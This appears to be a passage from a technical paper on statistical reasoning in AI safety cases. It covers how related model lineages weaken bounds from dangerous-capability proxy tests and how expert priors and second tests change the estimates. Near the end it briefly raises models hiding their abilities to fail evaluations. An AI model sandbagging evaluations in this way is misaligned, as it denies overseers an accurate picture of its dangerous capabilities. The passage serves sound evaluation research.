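Here θᵢ is model *i*'s own ability, *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of task *j*, *u*ₖ is the advantage that lineage *k* has on all tasks, and *v*ₖⱼ is its extra advantage on task *j*. Because *u*ₖ is the same for both tasks, it can't change which is harder. The order reverses for a lineage only if *v*ₖⱼ favours the threat task strongly enough.

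Hardy and colleagues give an idea of how large these terms are on a leaderboard where many entries are variants of a few base models. They added a term for the contributor to avoid counting related models as independent. Contributors accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, more than architecture and type of tuning together. The part that resembles *v*ₖⱼ, where a contributor's models do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark, was about 4 percent. Neither figure estimates r, since both describe average scores. The contributor label is also crude and partly reflects how well people documented their models.

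A multilevel model can use every model in a lineage without treating them as independent, and it can predict how often a new lineage will reverse the order. That prediction is only as accurate as the estimate of how much lineages differ. Suppose the gap in difficulty between the two tasks averages 3 across lineages, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of lineages reverse the order. But an estimate of 1.5 from eight lineages is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 3.1, which means a reversal rate of 0.1 to 16 percent. With 20 lineages, the reversal rate could still be from 0.4 to 9 percent.

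*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests at least 20 models for stable estimates of this kind, where each model is its own group. Economists have similar problems with grouped data, and MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the standard corrections can be unreliable in finite samples and often produce false positives. They recommend methods based on leaving out or resampling groups. These methods all require that analysts know the groups and that the groups are independent, and distillation between companies threatens both conditions.

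### Twenty-four models from eight lineages

Suppose evaluators test 24 models, three from each of eight lineages, and all 24 can do the threat task and pass the proxy. A developer's new model, from a ninth lineage, then fails the proxy. As in the earlier example, the chance that it could do the threat task was 20 percent before the test, and models that can't do the threat task fail the proxy half the time. The last column shows how likely the new model is to be dangerous if the violation rate is as high as the bound allows.

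| How evaluators count | Units | Upper bound on violation rate | Chance that the new model can do the threat task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | 24 | 12% | 5.5% |
| Correlation of 0.8 within lineages | 9.2 | 28% | 12% |
| Each lineage once | 8 | 31% | 13.5% |
| Each lineage once, two of them copies of others | 6 | 39% | 16% |

By counting all 24 models as independent units, the developer could claim in the safety case that at most 12 percent of models able to do the threat task would fail the proxy. This assumes that two models from one company are as independent as two from different companies. Research on shared mistakes makes that hard to believe, so a reviewer should reject the claim unless the developer can show that the three models in each lineage acquired the skills separately.

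Eight units would support the claim that at most 31 percent of lineages that acquire the threat ability would produce a model that fails the proxy, under the stated elicitation rules and if the next lineage arises in much the same way as these. This claim is weak because, in the worst case, failing the proxy lowers the chance that the new model is dangerous only from 20 percent to 13.5 percent, which is some evidence of safety but not enough for release.

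Expert judgement can strengthen the safety case. Suppose specialists study the attack before seeing any results and put the chance that the proxy is strictly necessary at 60 percent. If it isn't necessary, they consider every violation rate equally likely. After eight lineages with no violations, their estimate rises to 93 percent, and the chance that the next capable lineage violates the ordering falls to 0.7 percent. If they had started at 10 percent, the same results would raise their estimate only to 50 percent and leave a 5 percent chance of a violation. The difference comes entirely from the experts' initial estimate, so the safety case has to explain their reasons, including which other routes to the harm they considered. If they based that estimate on the same eight lineages, the developer would be counting the evidence twice.

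The developer could learn more by giving the new model the result of the proxy step, as described in the previous section. Suppose four out of five models that can do the threat task would pass this test, and models that can't do it always fail. If the new model fails, the 13.5 percent falls to about 3 percent. This calculation assumes that the two tests miss different models. If a model hides its abilities, or the evaluators' tools suit it badly, it could fail both tests for the same reason, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the second failure.
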